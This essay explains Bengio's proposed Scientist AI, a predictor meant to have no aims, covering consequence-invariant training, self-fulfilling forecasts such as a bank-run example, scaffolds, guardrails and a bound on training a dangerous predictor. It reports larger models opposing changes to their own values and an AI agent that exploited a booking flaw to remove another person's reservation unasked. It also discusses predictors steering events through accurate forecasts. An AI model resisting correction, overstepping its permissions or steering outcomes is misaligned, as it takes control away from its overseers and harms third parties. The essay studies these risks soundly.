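Researchers can partly measure how far better aims accompany greater skill. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. More capable models answered more consistently, with fewer circular preferences and choices that better fitted a utility function. But people would not welcome all of these preferences. One model valued the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from others. Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their own values.

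These results suggest that greater capability made the models' preferences more coherent but did not ensure that they were good. However, the models had to choose between short descriptions of outcomes, and their choices may not show what they would try to bring about if they could act. Different companies had also trained the models in different ways, so capability may not explain all of the differences between them. More capable models have appeared since, and they might answer the same questions differently.

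## An AI built only to predict: whether prediction can be kept apart from aims

If greater skill does not guarantee good aims, developers could try to build a very skilled AI that has no aims. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed such a system, Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without trying to bring anything about. He founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to build it.

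Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give an everyday example of what a predictor should avoid. A man in Australia asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the top of the list. Nobody had told it to do this, and it could not restore the reservation. A pure predictor would have estimated the man's chances without changing the list.

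### How the design works

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed an AI with two parts. One would produce theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Scientists could ask it to assess their hypotheses, and developers could use it to check what other AIs were about to do. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the design more formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

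They think there are two ways AIs can acquire aims that nobody chose. Language models learn from people's writing and may imitate the writers' drives, such as the desire to stay alive. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which encourages the models to choose answers for their effects.

To avoid imitation, the design changes the training data. Suppose a company states that its product is safe. A language model trained on that statement learns to write similar ones. The Scientist AI's data would record only that the company made the statement, with the source and date, and the predictor would have to work out separately whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would be recorded as facts.

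A company's statement that its product is safe may be weak evidence. Suppose half of such products are safe, and that 95% of companies with safe products call them safe, but so do 80% of companies with unsafe ones. The statement should then raise the predictor's probability that the product is safe from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Similarly, if someone writes that he would do anything to avoid dying, the predictor should learn something about him without coming to fear its own death.

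Statisticians call the 54% a posterior probability because it takes the evidence into account. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to approximate the posterior for every question people ask it. It would start from a prior, a set of initial probabilities that favours simpler theories, and update on all its data. Nobody could do this calculation exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate the results. Its training score would be perfect only if all its answers matched the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the evidence and not on what the answers would achieve, though it could still be wrong if the evidence were misleading.

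The design also requires consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor can learn that a shark warning would empty a beach, but emptying the beach would not improve its score. Developers must not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best, since that version might have done well by making the world easier to predict. Any records of what the forecasts led to can be used only as data for a later predictor.

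Any goal belongs in separate code, called the scaffold, which people can inspect. In an example from Lu and Bengio, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a security flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with limits people have set, then installs the patch, asks for approval or does something safer.

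### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower may default and therefore charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also covers forecasts that make themselves wrong, as when drivers hear that a road will be busy and avoid it. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people. Sometimes a prediction is meant to influence the outcome, as when doctors predict an illness to prevent it.

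Suppose an AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and their reaction depends on the forecast as follows.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| No announcement | 10% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% |

If the AI announces a 5% chance of a bank run, depositors stay calm and the forecast is accurate. If it announces 90%, they panic and that forecast is accurate too. Requiring the AI to announce an accurate forecast doesn't settle which of the two it should announce, although the choice probably determines whether there will be a run.

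We could break the tie by choosing the forecast with the smaller expected error, but this rule favours whichever forecast is closer to certainty. A common measure of error counts a run as 1 and no run as 0, and squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. An accurate forecast p then has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.09 at 90%, so the rule selects the calm forecast. If an alarming forecast of 99% also made itself true, its expected error would be about 0.01, and an AI that minimised error would choose to cause the run.

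Minimising error can even favour an inaccurate forecast. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2.5 points to that chance. A forecast of about 63.3% matches the chance it produces and has an expected squared error of 0.232. A forecast of 70% produces a chance of only 65%, yet its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.230, because the higher forecast makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

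In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the 70% forecast is performatively optimal because it has the lowest expected error once we count its own effects. The 63.3% forecast is performatively stable because the outcomes it produces give the forecaster no reason to change it. For the bank, forecasts of 5% and 90% are both stable.

Developers often retrain a model on what happened after its earlier predictions. A forecaster that covers many similar banks and keeps correcting its announced figure towards what happens will end up near 5% if it starts at 10%, and near 90% if it starts at 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining leads to a stable forecast that is close to optimal. One condition is that outcomes do not respond too strongly to forecasts. The bank example does not meet this condition, because raising the forecast from 10% to 70% raises the chance of a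 run by 79 points.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that in some self-fulfilling cases stability is "a vacuous guarantee of performance". Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes but whose forecasts no feasible test can distinguish from the truth.

A series of accurate forecasts could also steer events towards a target. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. Forecasting any probability between 25% and 75% that it will go up makes that the true probability. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate.

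Their formal definition of consequence-invariance rules out this strategy. Roughly, if two futures are mirror images and were equally likely beforehand, the predictor must treat them alike, so it cannot favour 10 over −10. But the predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The definition may not help much with the bank either, because a run and a quiet day are not mirror images.

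### Two answers to the self-fulfilling forecast

In a 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest having the AI make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. For the bank, it could then give only the 10% chance of a run without an announcement, but announcing this figure would lower the true chance to 6%. The forecast might still be useful if people understood what it meant, but an official deciding whether to publish it needs to know what would happen if she did. The proposal also includes a guardrail, a second copy of the AI that would withhold a forecast if the forecast's influence, such as swaying an election, broke ethical guidelines that someone would have to write.

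The 2026 paper has a better answer, in which the predictor separately estimates how likely a run would be after each possible announcement. It can report that announcing 5% would lead to a 5% chance and that announcing 90% would lead to a 90% chance, without preferring either. The scaffold then chooses between them by criteria that people have written and audited, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely. If no forecast would make itself true, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

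The guardrail also compares the odds of a run after each forecast with the odds if nothing is announced. Without an announcement, the odds are 1 to 9. Announcing 90% would make them 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high, so a guardrail that allowed at most a doubling would withhold this forecast. Announcing 5% would lower the odds, so the guardrail would allow it.

This answers the worry that the predictor must secretly choose between futures, if it estimates the effects of both announcements honestly. That may be difficult, because there may be few records of how depositors react to an AI's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases for the predictor to learn from.

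However, the system as a whole still needs an end. The scaffold announces 5% because its designers want to prevent runs. A regulator who thought the bank was corrupt, and that failure now would be better than failure in a year, might choose 90%, and her forecast would be just as accurate.

Silence can also do harm. If depositors learn that the system withholds only alarming forecasts, its silence could start a run. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, but accept that cases where this is risky need separate analysis. Withholding a forecast may also protect some people while harming others. If a bank is so weak that 90% is the only forecast that would be accurate once published, saying nothing may help the bank but leaves its depositors without a warning.

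### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if it never rewards the predictor for steering events. The central theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the probability that this happens. The designers choose a harm to guard against, such as the AI escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answered.

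Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their training score, which reflects how far their answers are from the posterior. Before training, when a predictor's settings are random, some share of the predictors in each group is dangerous. Let R be the largest such share in any group, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the share within a group. The theorem says that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

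If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative. Nobody knows R or C, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. Whether the proven bound is reassuring therefore depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

Their argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, the predictor might have to approve 10,000 harmful replies. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is a decimal point followed by 19,999 zeros and a 1. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling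 Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with aims occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

But a neural network's mistakes are often related. A predictor that failed to detect the harm in flattery might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say their calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, though, the calculation gives much less reason to believe that R is tiny. They also accept that dangerous predictors could be more common if harmful errors barely affected the training score.

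They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training score favours harm. This is plausible and is the main benefit of consequence-invariant training. But training could still make dangerous predictors more common by accident if it rewards something that tends to accompany danger. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but finding none would not prove the claim, because they could have missed some.

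A simpler result does not depend on R or C. With enough computing power, the predictor should come close to the posterior, so the system will be safe if a system using the exact posterior would be safe. This requires that the data contain enough information to recognise the danger, and that many forecasts, each passing the guardrail, do not add up to a disaster.

The theorem covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own misalignment. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, data selected to mislead the predictor, or the effects of several predictors interacting. It also does not prevent people from using an honest predictor to cause harm.

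So far this is an argument about a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting source texts must achieve but give no finished method, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. In July 2026, a month after the paper first appeared, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models and that the organization had not decided on an eventual product. Neither source describes a complete Scientist AI or a test of whether one would remain free of aims.

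### Choosing what to look up

A useful predictor has to make choices. To estimate the chance of a bank run, it could read the bank's accounts, run a simulation or search for rumours online, and it may not have time for all three. Choosing among them looks like means-ends reasoning. Having to reason this way may make the predictor an agent, but more active AIs may make it obsolete if it can't.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can make these choices. The scaffold may use a tool only to bring the predictor's answer to the current question closer to the posterior, and it passes the result to the predictor only as further evidence. If a learned program selects the tools, developers should define its success as improving the predictor's training score, not as achieving some effect in the world.

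This gives the search the narrow end of answering the current question accurately. That end seems fairly harmless, but using a tool to pursue it can change the events being forecast. Phoning a thousand depositors to ask whether they are worried could start a bank run, which would then be easy to predict. If developers rewarded the program for forecasts that came true, it might learn to make the calls. The reply avoids this by having developers reward closeness to the posterior instead. But since nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, they would have to use an approximate measure and make sure that provoking a run did not improve the program's score.

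The reply also does not determine which questions the system should answer. A finance minister may want it to spend the night studying the bank, while an investor may want it to study a share price. Prediction alone gives no reason to prefer either request, so someone has to decide whose question matters more.

### Where ends enter

A programmer could turn an honest predictor into an agent with a few lines of code that list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the most promising one. The physician and the poisoner would both get accurate answers from the predictor, because consequence-invariant training keeps it from having its own aims but does not make its forecasts less useful to other people. A guardrail could block the poisoner's questions, but not if he had his own copy of the predictor and removed the guardrail.

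Designers also have to choose which harm the guardrail should prevent and how much extra risk to accept, much as a city has to decide how many people to jail to prevent one missed court date. Bengio and colleagues think that a definition of harm that could withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve the problem of giving AIs the right aims. They say an imperfect definition is enough here, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. This is more convincing when the guardrail checks the predictor's own forecasts than when it checks a capable agent's plans, because the agent might find a kind of harm that the definition left out.

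The designers could ask the predictor what they ought to aim at. Its data would include moral claims, but only as records that people had made them. Bengio and colleagues take no position on whether a claim such as "torture is wrong" can be true, and say that if it can, the predictor is still not guaranteed to find the moral truth. Parfit thought there were truths about which ends are worth having, so he might hope that the predictor would find them. But even if it were certain that a bank run would be bad, the system would announce 5% only because people had written a scaffold that avoids bad outcomes.
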